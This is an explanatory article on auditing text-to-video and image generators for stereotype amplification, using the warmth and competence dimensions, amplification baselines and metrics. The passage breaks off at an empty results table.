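# Measuring stereotype amplification in text-to-video models with warmth and competence

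## What do warmth and competence describe in stereotypes?

Text-to-video models are AI systems that generate video clips from written prompts. They learn from very large collections of captioned images and video, and the people in their clips can reproduce stereotypes from that material. Stereotypes are beliefs about what members of a social group are like, and many social psychologists describe these beliefs along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, honest and well-meaning a person or group seems to others, and competence is how able and assertive they seem. Researchers have used the two dimensions to examine language models and still-image generators, but no published audit yet appears to apply both to generated video.

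An invented clip shows what warmth and competence might add. For the prompt "an older man makes breakfast", a white-haired man smiles at the camera, hums, pours coffee beside the cup, and looks around the kitchen as if he has forgotten why he came in. An auditor who only counts the people shown would record one man aged over 65. If the auditor repeats the prompt for older women and for older people of several ethnic groups, the tally may be balanced even if every person is shown as kindly and confused, because the stereotype is in how they are portrayed. A single score for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) would not help much either, because the smile would raise it and the spilled coffee would lower it, leaving it near neutral. On separate scales, the clip would score high in warmth and low in competence, which is also where American survey respondents place the stereotype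 of older people.

### The stereotype content model

Warmth describes what people think a group intends, and competence describes how capable they think it is of carrying out those intentions. Someone who meets a stranger wants to know both. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed what became known as the stereotype content model in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They argued that many stereotypes rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other, whereas social psychologists had long treated prejudice as disliking a group and thinking badly of it in every respect. The flattering half of a mixed stereotype may help sustain the unflattering half. On this account, praising housewives or old people for their sweetness rewards a subordinate group for staying where it is.

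To test this, the researchers first asked 31 students and residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, what types of people they thought society sorts into groups. They compiled a list of 23 groups from the answers and some additions of their own. Then 73 students and 38 other adults rated each group from 1 to 5 on nine traits, including "intelligent" and "confident" for competence and "sincere" and "good natured" for warmth. The instructions asked how American society views each group and told respondents to set aside their personal beliefs, so the scores measure what respondents think the shared stereotype is.

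The researchers took some groups on that list from their own theory, so they could be accused of choosing cases to fit it. For a second study, with 148 students, they used only groups nominated by new respondents. They had specifically asked these respondents for low-status groups and for groups they belonged to, and used 25 groups in all. The researchers excluded drug dealers, whose warmth score of 1.45 was far below every other group's. A cluster analysis, which puts groups with similar scores together, then found one cluster in each corner of the warmth–competence space and a fifth in the middle.

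Participants rated older people as warmer than they were competent across studies. In the first study, older people's warmth score exceeded their competence score by just under one point in both samples, and in the second by 1.29 points. Four further samples, from Colorado, Massachusetts, Wisconsin and Florida, gave them an average of 4.15 for warmth and 3.02 for competence. The Florida participants lived in a retirement community, and they described the stereotype in the same terms as the undergraduates did.

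The middle cluster held Black people, Hispanics, Muslims, gay men, Native Americans, blue-collar workers and young people, all with scores close to 3 on both dimensions. These scores are harder to interpret because they could mean that Americans share no clear stereotype of the group, or that two opposite stereotypes cancel out. Fiske and colleagues had evidence of cancelling for Black people. In the first study, respondents placed "Black professionals" among the competent but cold groups and "poor Blacks" among the groups low on both dimensions, next to poor Whites. The wording of an auditor's prompt therefore matters, because "a Black man" and "a Black professional" may produce different stereotypes, and a neutral average for the broader label would not show that the narrower ones are neutral too.

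According to the model, stereotypes come partly from how people see a group's place in society. Groups with high perceived status, meaning prestigious jobs and economic success, should seem competent, and groups seen as competitors for resources should seem cold. Status and competence correlated almost perfectly across groups, at .98 for students and .97 for other adults on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second study, the researchers addressed the possible objection that the questionnaire measured one thing twice by dropping the item on education and adding traits such as "capable" and "skillful". The correlation stayed at .98. Competition and warmth were less closely related, at −.68 and −.53 in the two samples of the first study and −.64 in the second. The relation was weaker still within the ratings of single respondents, averaging between −.11 and −.31 in those samples. Status therefore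 predicts a culture's average stereotype of competence better than competition predicts its average stereotype of warmth. Both findings are survey correlations, so neither shows that a change in a group's status would change its stereotype.

### Pity, envy, help and neglect

The same researchers asked another 55 students what emotions each group evokes. Older and disabled people drew pity (3.66 on the five-point scale) and hardly any envy. Rich people, professionals and Asians drew both envy and admiration. The model predicted contempt for poor, homeless and welfare-dependent people. They did draw more contempt than anyone else (2.50), but they drew even more pity (3.39). This was the only one of the study's twenty predictions that clearly failed.

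In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) examined how stereotypes and emotions relate to behaviour. They ran two correlational studies with 616 people, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. They linked warmth to active treatment, as people tend to help groups that seem warm and harass groups that seem cold. Competence was linked to passive treatment, meaning that people tend to associate with groups that seem competent and neglect those that do not. Emotions predicted these tendencies better than stereotypes did. The table lists the tendencies beside the clusters and scores from the second study in the 2002 paper.

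| Stereotype | Example groups (United States, 2002) | Mean competence | Mean warmth | Main emotion | Behavioural tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | middle-class people, Christians, students | 3.78 | 3.79 | admiration | help and association |
| Warm, not competent | elderly people, disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | pity | help, but also neglect |
| Competent, not warm | rich people, Asians, professionals | 4.29 | 3.23 | envy | association, but also harassment |
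| Neither | homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | contempt, mixed with pity | harassment and neglect |

"Not warm" is relative here, since 3.23 is above the midpoint of the scale. The second row fits the man in the kitchen. People who hold that stereotype may carry his shopping but also leave him out of decisions, and an auditor who scored only the friendliness of the portrayal would see no problem. Cuddy and colleagues studied attitudes to groups and did not show participants generated clips, so their studies don't establish whether such clips push viewers towards pity or neglect.

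### Rival accounts of the dimensions

Respondents in the 2002 studies had little chance to bring up a third dimension, because the questionnaires offered only traits that belonged to two. Koch (2016), in *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, objected that if researchers ask people to rate cars on their airbags and their top speed, they can place every car on a map with those two axes, regardless of how people would compare cars on their own. The pilot question may also have skewed the list of groups, since it suggested ethnicity, race, gender, occupation and ability as examples of what makes a group.

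Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, tried to find the dimensions without naming any in advance. Some participants listed the groups that make up society. Others judged how similar the most frequently listed groups were, without being told what to compare them on. The researchers averaged these judgements and drew a map that places similar groups close together. New participants then rated the groups on more than twenty candidate dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers found the line through the centre of the map along which the groups' positions best matched their ratings.

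Agency and beliefs each matched a line on the map almost perfectly. Agency, or socioeconomic success, is related to competence but also includes wealth and power. Beliefs range from conservative to progressive. Communion, the ABC model's word for warmth, matched no line and peaked in the centre of the map. Groups with average agency and average beliefs seemed warm, while managers, homeless people, punks and religious people seemed colder. This pattern held across seven studies with 4,451 participants, and the model is named after agency, beliefs and communion. If the pattern fully explained warmth, a group would seem warm simply because it was average on the other two dimensions.

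Proponents of the stereotype content model and the ABC model then designed a set of studies together, published in 2020 as *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (Koch, Imhoff and colleagues). They suspected that averaging ratings across people had hidden warmth. If one rater gives men 0 and women 100 for warmth, and another does the reverse, both groups average 50, even though each rater saw a large difference. The data supported this suspicion. Among 2,356 people, with samples from the United States, Germany, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and South Africa, raters agreed less about groups' warmth than about their agency or beliefs. One reason is that people judge a group to be warm when it resembles them in agency and beliefs, so conservatives and progressives find different groups likeable. When the researchers modelled each person's judgements separately, warmth, agency and beliefs all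 appeared as dimensions. Proponents of the stereotype content model conceded that people spontaneously use beliefs, and proponents of the ABC model conceded that they use warmth, at least when judging similarity.

This complicates comparisons between a model's output and human stereotypes. A published competence score for a group reflects something most raters agree on, but a warmth score may be the average of people who disagree for systematic reasons, so its value will depend on who filled in the questionnaire.

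In a broader attempt to reconcile the models, *Navigating the Social World* brought together proponents of five of them. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues proposed neutral names for the dimensions the models share. The vertical dimension, getting ahead, covers competence and agency, and its two facets are ability and assertiveness. The horizontal dimension, getting along, covers warmth and communion, and its facets are friendliness and morality. Beliefs can be a third dimension, depending on context. The facets matter for video because friendliness is far easier to show in a few seconds than honesty, so an auditor who reports "warmth" may have measured smiling.

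The five camps still disagreed on some points, including how warmth and competence vary together. When people compare just two groups whose status differs moderately and legitimately, they tend to compensate: they judge the more powerful group as more competent than warm and the less powerful group as warmer than competent. When they rate a long list of groups, the two scores can be unrelated or rise together.

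*A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2022) dropped the rating scales and analysed how 1,470 participants in four studies described groups in their own words. The descriptions confirmed the dimensions of the earlier models and added others, including appearance, health and geographic origin, for a total of about 14. Susan Fiske also co-authored the 2002 model, so one of its own creators helped extend it. An audit that measures only warmth and competence can miss stereotypes on the other dimensions. A video model that put every Muslim woman in a mosque would repeat a stereotype about beliefs, and one that made every older person frail would repeat a stereotype about health. The first stereotype might not change either the warmth or the competence score. Testing would have to show whether the extra dimensions also help predict which groups a model caricatures.

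### What holds across cultures

Abele and colleagues report that findings from the stereotype content model generalise to about 50 countries. People around the world see older and disabled people as warm but incompetent, and rich people and entrepreneurs as competent but cold. In most societies, people rate citizens and the middle class high on both dimensions, and refugees and homeless people low on both. In a cross-national analysis, *Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence* (Durante, Fiske and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of about .9 between status and competence, with a range from .74 to .99.

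The number of groups with a mixed stereotype varies more. Mixed stereotypes are most common in unequal countries with a moderate level of conflict. In very equal and peaceful societies, nearly everyone counts as part of the in-group, and in societies with the most conflict, people divide into "us" and "them", so in both, warmth and competence tend to rise and fall together. The researchers explain the effect of inequality by saying that mixed stereotypes make inequality seem less harsh, since a poor group seems compensated for its poverty if it is seen as good-hearted.

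For a video model with users in many countries, the American scores from 2002 are therefore a reasonable first guess about older people or the rich, but a poor guide to groups whose position depends on local history. For example, most of the groups that the participants in Tamil Nadu named were castes that appear on no American list.

### Direction and representativeness

Survey scores such as those in the table measure direction, which is whether people see a group as warm or cold, competent or incompetent. They don't measure how prominent each dimension is in the stereotype, which Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) call representativeness in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*. In their example, Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly high on both warmth and competence, but when they list characteristics freely, they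 mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors. "Unassertive" and "smart" both count towards the representativeness of competence, since both words are about competence.

Nicolas and Caliskan tested whether language models also separate representativeness from direction. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to list characteristics that American culture associates with a range of social categories, and they took embeddings from a second model, SBERT. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence, image or clip, so that items with related meanings lie close together. The words nearest to "nurse", for example, give a rough picture of what the model associates with nurses. The researchers then scored both kinds of output using dictionaries of warmth and competence words. Direction accounted for only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in representativeness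 when the inputs were category names. The overlap was larger for surnames typical of Hispanic, Asian and White Americans, reaching 37 per cent for warmth in ChatGPT.

They report differences between groups as Cohen's d, an effect size that recurs throughout research on bias. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual scores spread:

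d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

A d of 0 means no difference, and by a common convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In ChatGPT's answers, "engineer" and "musician" had almost the same direction for competence (d = 0.07), but competence words were far more frequent for engineers (d = 1.36). Christians and Hindus had almost the same direction for warmth (d = 0.08) but very different representativeness (d = 3.38). Some other pairs are less convincing. Men and women count as similar in the direction of warmth because the test just missed statistical significance, but the difference was large (d = 1.00), and a non-significant result from a small set of words is weak evidence that two groups are alike.

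The distinction also applies to pictures, although this study used only text. In a set of fifty nurse clips and fifty doctor clips, every nurse clip might show someone holding a patient's hand and every doctor clip someone reading a scan. If viewers rated everyone as both kind and capable on a scale from 1 to 5, an audit of direction would show no difference between the groups, but a count of what the clips are about would. Representativeness also affects how much direction matters. In ChatGPT's data, the direction of competence predicted the model's overall evaluation of a category when competence was prominent in the stereotype, but not when it was marginal.

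### How the models and the measuring tools work

Most text-to-video models use diffusion. The system converts the prompt into embeddings, then starts from random noise in a compressed representation of the whole clip and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates what a clip that fits the prompt would look like. A decoder then turns the result into frames, and several recent systems also generate sound. Each new starting noise produces a different clip, so an auditor needs many clips per prompt to assess a model. Some services also have a language model expand the user's prompt before generation. If it turns "an older man makes breakfast" into a paragraph about a gentle grandfather in a cardigan, the stereotype came from the expanded prompt rather than the video network.

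Researchers often use other models to score large numbers of clips. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two networks on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings. A researcher can then measure, without human raters, whether a frame's embedding is closer to that of "a competent person" or "an incompetent person". A vision-language model takes images or video together with a question and answers in words, so a researcher can ask it to rate how friendly the man in the kitchen seems on a scale from 1 to 5. Both kinds of model learned from material that people made, so their scores may reflect stereotypes in that material. For example, a model that associates grey hair with confusion could rate a grey-haired person as confused even if the clip shows no sign of confusion.

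The models under study also change quickly. OpenAI's Sora, one of the best known, is the subject of several studies of bias in generated video. In March 2026 the company announced that it would drop Sora to narrow its focus and free computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It also reversed its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*. The app and the website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, through which researchers' own programs could request clips.

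Published results on Sora therefore describe a product that the public can no longer use, and nobody can check them by rerunning the prompts. When Sora's app appeared in autumn 2025, its main competitors were Google's Veo, Runway's Gen series, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance and Alibaba's Wan. An audit that starts in late 2026 is more likely to test the current versions of those models. Wan has a practical advantage for research because auditors can download the weights of several versions, keep a copy and rerun the same test years later.

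## When does a model amplify a stereotype and not merely repeat it?

A model amplifies a stereotype when its output is more stereotyped than a stated baseline, so the same clips can show a lot of amplification, a little or none, depending on the baseline. Suppose men hold 60% of the jobs in some occupation, and 85% of the training images whose captions name the occupation show men. If a video model shows a man 90% of the time when users ask for someone in that job, the share of men is 30 percentage points higher than in the workforce but only 5 points higher than in the training images.

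| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Model's excess | What the excess measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | distance from an even split |
| Workforce | 60% | 30 points | distortion of the occupation as it is |
| Training data | 85% | 5 points | skew the model added to its data |

The training data are the right baseline for tracing the source of a skew. In this example they account for most of it, so a developer would gain more from changing the data than the model. The workforce is a better baseline if viewers may take the clips as representative of the occupation, as with stock footage in a news report, although someone has to choose the country and year. Equal shares suit a careers film for schools, which is meant to show that anyone could do the job. They work less well with many groups of unequal size, since giving each of ten ethnic groups a tenth of the roles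 would show small minorities far more often than viewers meet them.

The direction of the difference can also depend on the baseline. A model that showed 60% men would match the workforce, exceed an equal split by 10 points and fall 25 points below its training data. Researchers haven't settled on one definition of "amplification". *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits, reserves the term for a shift away from the proportions in the training data, but some of the best-known results use workforce statistics as the baseline.

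### From image labels to image generators

The first measure of amplification came from models that labelled photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name what people in a picture were doing and who was doing it. For each activity, they compared each gender's share in the training labels with its share in the model's labels for new photographs. They then averaged the change over activities that already leaned towards that gender:

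mean amplification = average of (share in the model's labels − share in the training labels)

Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training set and 16% in the model's labels. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 points, and it rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the training labels. Such a model relies on correlations in its training data when the visual evidence is weak. If the image doesn't clearly show the gender of the person at the stove, "woman" is the label more likely to be correct, and repeatedly choosing it produces a larger skew than the data had.

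In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested an image generator against US labour statistics. They generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion, a model with public weights. They assigned each face a race (White, Black or Asian) and a gender by finding the groups of photographs whose average CLIP embeddings were closest to the face's own. By this method, 99% of the software developers were White, compared with 56% of software developers in the American workforce, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP, so the classification wasn't independent of the model, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points.

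Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) argue in *How I Met Your Bias* that a gap between a model's output and labour statistics doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or only replicated it. In the worked example, 25 of the 30 points above the workforce share were already in the training data.

### The amplification paradox

A model learns to fit its training data, so it is odd that it should exaggerate them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could investigate this because Stable Diffusion's training images and captions were public. They took 62 occupations, generated 500 images of each with each of four prompts, and compared the share of women with that in training images whose captions named the occupation. Their formula measures how much further the output is from an even split than the data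 are:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. Amplification, A, is how much farther G is from 50 than T is. For engineers, G was 10 and T was 25, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

The researchers then noticed that the training captions differed from the test prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, against 30% of those showing men. Captions that say only "mechanic" therefore accompany pictures of men more often than mechanic captions do overall, and auditors' prompts also leave out gender. Among engineer captions without gender words, only 10% of the images showed women, the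 same share as in the model's output. Some words also had a wider range of meanings in the captions than in the model's images. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a basketball club, but the model drew heads of state.

The measured amplification fell as the researchers made the two sides more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
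| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure somewhat understates amplification, because many captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always follows them. When the prompts were captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points. That is still small, and it supports the view that Stable Diffusion mostly learned the associations in its data.

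The correction matters for explaining a skew and deciding how to fix it, for example by rewriting captions to resemble what users type. It matters less for describing what people see, because users type short prompts, and a user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten. In the worked example, if 90% of the images with gender-free captions showed men, the 5-point excess over the training data would disappear, but the 30-point excess over the workforce would remain.

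The study also gives a reason to distrust any result from a single prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

### Measures since the paradox

One way to avoid the mismatch is to do without prompts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, and let them produce 10,000 images with no text at all. They define bias as the difference between an attribute's share and its share in some ideal distribution. When they subtract the bias of the data from the bias of the output, the ideal cancels out:

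(P_generated − P_ideal) − (P_data − P_ideal) = P_generated − P_data

Measuring what the model added therefore doesn't require agreement on the ideal. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the average shift fell to 0.71 points for the celebrity photographs and 0.98 for the clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, it never went below 3.25 and 4.73 points, respectively. The researchers trace the difference to the classifier's cut-off. If many faces lie close to the cut-off between "smiling" and "not smiling", a slight drift in the images moves many of them across it. Warmth and competence also come in degrees, so an audit that sorted clips into "competent" and "incompetent" could report amplification that came largely from its choice of cut-off, a problem that average ratings avoid.

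Whether a model amplifies a stereotype depends on its generation settings as well as its weights. Roos and colleagues varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. They used models trained on deliberately skewed sets, including one of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The output was less skewed than the training set with low guidance and few steps, and more skewed with high guidance. They suggest that high guidance pushes images towards the average of a category, which is usually the stereotyped version. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion's output ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% when only the number of steps changed. Users of a closed video service usually can't see or change such settings, so an audit of the service measures the combined effect of the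 model and the operator's choices.

Other metrics try to separate a stereotype from a general default. *BiasIG* (2026) uses real-world shares as its target and adds a score that compares opposite prompts to distinguish "ignorance" from "discrimination". The score moves towards ignorance if a model shows too many White people for both "rich" and "poor", and towards discrimination if it shows too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". An auditor could apply the same test to "a competent person" and "an incompetent person".

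A model may show too many women when the prompt asks for a nurse, or too many nurses when the prompt asks for a woman, and a single score would mix the two. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) measures the two directions separately for image captions, as *DPA* (2024) does for classifiers. *DPA* also divides the difference between the model's bias and the data's bias by their sum. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.33 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.06, so the same increase counts for more when the data had little bias.

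### A slope for warmth and competence

Warmth and competence have no baseline comparable to workforce statistics, since no census measures, for example, how competent older people are. For closed models, the training data are also unavailable for comparison. The remaining baseline is human beliefs, which surveys such as those behind the stereotype content model measure.

A correlation between a model's output and survey data can't establish that the model amplifies a stereotype. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of the association between an occupation and men in Sora's videos correlated at .93 with men's share of that occupation. This means that occupations with a larger share of men tend to be more strongly associated with men in the videos, but it doesn't show whether the videos are more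 lopsided than the workforce. If men hold 40%, 50% and 60% of three jobs and a model shows them in 10%, 50% and 90% of its videos, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model has quadrupled every deviation from an even split.

The multiplier is the slope of a line, and an auditor could estimate one for each dimension. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, and no published video audit appears to have used it. For each group, h is the survey rating of the stereotype minus the survey rating of "a person". Similarly, m is the rating of the group's generated portrayals minus the rating of portrayals generated for "a person". Both use the same scale, and the auditor fits a line through zero:

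m = b·h, with b = Σ(h·m) / Σh²

Suppose three groups have competence stereotypes of h = −0.6, 0.9 and −1.0, and their portrayals score m = −0.9, 1.2 and −1.6. The products h·m are 0.54, 1.08 and 1.60, which sum to 3.22, and the squares of h sum to 2.17. So b = 3.22 / 2.17, or about 1.48, which means the model portrays these groups about 1.5 times as far from "a person" as survey respondents place them.

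A slope above 1 means that the model amplifies the stereotype relative to human beliefs. Between 0 and 1, the portrayals lean the same way as the stereotype but less strongly. Below 0, they reverse it, for example by showing older people as more competent than average. A slope of exactly 1 means that the model reproduces the stereotype at full strength, so it shouldn't count as a pass.

A slope near 0 can also mislead. With the same three values of h, portrayals at m = 1.5, 1.0 and 0 give a slope of exactly 0, even though the model shows two of the groups as much more competent than "a person". The model would have its own pattern of portrayal, unrelated to the human one. Something similar happens in text. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and language models interpret ambiguous material when they have to consider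 what others believe. People exaggerated real group differences in the data, but the models produced stereotypes that had no basis in human responses. An auditor should therefore report both the slope and how far each group lies from the line.

Subtracting the rating of "a person" removes any tendency the model has to make everyone smile or look capable, but it also makes the result depend on who the model depicts for that prompt. If the prompt mostly returns young White men, their values of m will be near zero by construction, and every other group will seem to deviate from them.

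Errors in h pull the slope towards zero. If the survey scores scatter randomly around the true stereotypes, the h values spread out more than they should, and the fitted line becomes flatter to cover them. On average:

measured b = true b × reliability of h

Reliability here is the share of the variation in h that reflects real differences between groups. With a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1.2 would be estimated as 0.96, so a model that amplifies a stereotype would appear to weaken it slightly. Random errors in m make the estimate less certain but don't bias it. The underestimate is likely to be larger for warmth, because people disagree more about which groups are warm. A lower slope for warmth than for competence could therefore come from the survey rather than the model.

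The closest published relative of this slope concerns political parties. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared where Republicans and Democrats placed themselves on survey questions with where language models and other people placed the parties. They used an equation from research on stereotypes as exaggerated truths:

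believed position of a group = (1 + γ) × its actual position − γ × the other group's actual position

Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With γ = 0.5, the believed Republican position is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. The same rule puts Democrats at 2, so a real gap of 2 points becomes a believed gap of 4. On questions from the American National Election Studies, the language models exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did. That study used group members' statements about themselves as its baseline, whereas the slope b uses outsiders' beliefs. Those beliefs may already be exaggerated, so a value above 1 could mean that a model exaggerates them further.

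### When everyone in a group looks alike

A slope compares averages, which don't show how much the members of a group differ. If every older man in a hundred clips is equally forgetful, the average may match the survey exactly, but the clips leave out nearly all the variety among older men.

Research on caricature covers both problems. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) studied language models that answer in the role of a particular kind of person, and set two criteria for caricature. The answers must differ recognisably from those given in the role of "a person" (individuation), and they must overstate the characteristics that set the group apart (exaggeration). A portrayal that distorts a group beyond recognition doesn't count, so a negative slope wouldn't be a caricature. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity when it answered a question about computers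 in the role of a nonbinary person, but wrote about computers when it answered in the role of "a person".

To measure individuation, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart by their embeddings. To measure exaggeration, they scored each answer on a scale from 0, if it resembled what "a person" said about the topic, to 1, if it resembled what the group member said when given no topic. Political and marginalised groups, and general, uncontroversial topics, produced the most caricature. The method could also work for the older man making breakfast, with clips of "a person makes breakfast" marking 0 and clips of "an older man" with no activity marking 1. The score would indicate how much of the clip is about being old and how much is about breakfast.

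For Cheng and colleagues, sameness is a harm that caricature causes and not one of its criteria. In an audit of images or video it deserves its own number, because a model can exaggerate a group's average without making its members alike, and the reverse. In this wider sense, a caricature has two parts: exaggerated traits and lost variety. The simplest measure of the second part is a ratio of variances:

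V = variance of ratings among the group's clips / variance of ratings among comparison clips

If competence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 for the group and 0.8 for the comparison, V = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25, so the group's ratings have a quarter of the comparison's variance. The choice of comparison matters here too, because "a person" can be of any age or sex and should vary more than "an older man" even in a fair model. "A younger man" is a better comparison. Ratings also bunch together near the ends of a scale, which can make a group rated very high or very low look more uniform than it is.

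People who look alike can still get different ratings, so several image studies measure similarity by comparing embeddings instead. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) builds on their approach with a "homogeneity gap", the average similarity of images within a group minus their average similarity to images of other groups. In all three models it tested, images classified as Black were the most alike. The embedding may confound this result, because a network that distinguishes dark-skinned faces less finely would make them appear more alike than they are.

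### Amplification through the audience

A model that only repeats a stereotype could still strengthen it if the pictures change what viewers believe. The baseline for measuring this change is the viewers' judgement before they saw the pictures.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to a neural network and back to people, in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. Fifty participants looked briefly at arrays of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. A new group then made the same judgements and saw the network's answer after each of their own. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50%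 beforehand to 56% on average, and reached 61% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

The researchers also tested why the network had amplified the bias. They trained one copy on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", and it reproduced that bias. A second copy, trained on random labels with the same bias, chose "more sad" every time. The less a network can learn from the data about the right answer, the more it gains by always choosing the more common one, which fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in image labelling.

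A further experiment used images generated by Stable Diffusion, which had made White men 85% of its "financial managers". Before seeing these images, participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time. After viewing sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each, they picked him 38.2% of the time. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. Participants made their second choices right after the exposure, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

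Other experiments also suggest that AI-generated content can increase people's biases, and that it can reduce them. In a preregistered experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, generated faces that lacked diversity increased viewers' racial and gender biases and inclusive ones reduced them, whether or not a label identified the images as AI-generated. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied traits more directly in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments with 782 people, they used character descriptions from GPT-3.5 as recommendations in a first-impressions task. Descriptions with stereotypically gendered traits increased participants' stereotyping above its starting level, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it. These studies used still images or text, so the size of any effect from video is unknown.

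People who make content also pass stereotypes on when they choose among a model's outputs. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. The tools produced more stereotypical pictures than counter-stereotypical ones, and people were more likely to pick a stereotypical picture when they were offered more of them. Their existing biases added to the effect. Participants who were made aware of the stereotypes corrected their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful. Most people may well consider the stereotype of the kindly, forgetful older man harmless, so a warning might do little to stop them from choosing a clip that shows it.

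## What happens when image models are asked for a warm or a competent person?

Surveys on the stereotype content model name a group and ask which traits people attach to it. A trait prompt, such as "a competent person", instead names the trait and leaves the group open. The image model still has to give the person a sex, an age and a skin colour, so the auditor counts how often each group appears across many pictures. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough did an early version of this test with a search engine. They found in 2017 that Bing returned more pictures of women for traits such as emotionality and more pictures of men for traits such as intelligence, according to In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?*.

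The counts need a comparison with "a person", since a model may show mostly men whatever the trait. One way to make the comparison is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (men ÷ women for "a competent person") / (men ÷ women for "a person")

A ratio of 1 means that the trait word doesn't change the balance of men and women. The ratio also connects the count to the survey question. Suppose a model had learned exactly how often captions use each trait word for each sex, and "a person" returned men and women in the same proportions as the captions. By Bayes' rule, the odds ratio for "competent" would then equal the share of men whom captions call competent divided by the same share for women. Real models aren't that exact, but this is why counting who appears can reveal which traits a model associates with each sex.

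### Sixteen pairs of adjectives

In *A Friendly Face* (2023), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi appear to have run the first test of this kind on image generators. They used 16 pairs of opposite adjectives from the ABC model. Six pairs describe agency ("powerless" and "powerful"), four describe beliefs ("traditional" and "modern") and six describe communion, or warmth ("dishonest" and "sincere"). In October 2022 they generated 12 portraits for each adjective with each of DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They also generated 24 portraits of "a person" for comparison, for a total of 408 images per generator.

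The researchers replaced "warm" and "cold" in the original list with "friendly" and "unfriendly", because a prompt for a cold person could produce someone who was freezing. All three researchers labelled every image for gender, skin colour and age, and they averaged their labels. For example, if two saw darker skin (+1) and the third saw something in between (0), the image scored 0.67. They agreed most about gender and least about skin colour, partly because the lighting varied.

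They derived their predictions from North American surveys. The table compares each prediction with the result. "Reversed" means a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction.

| Prediction | DALL·E 2 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
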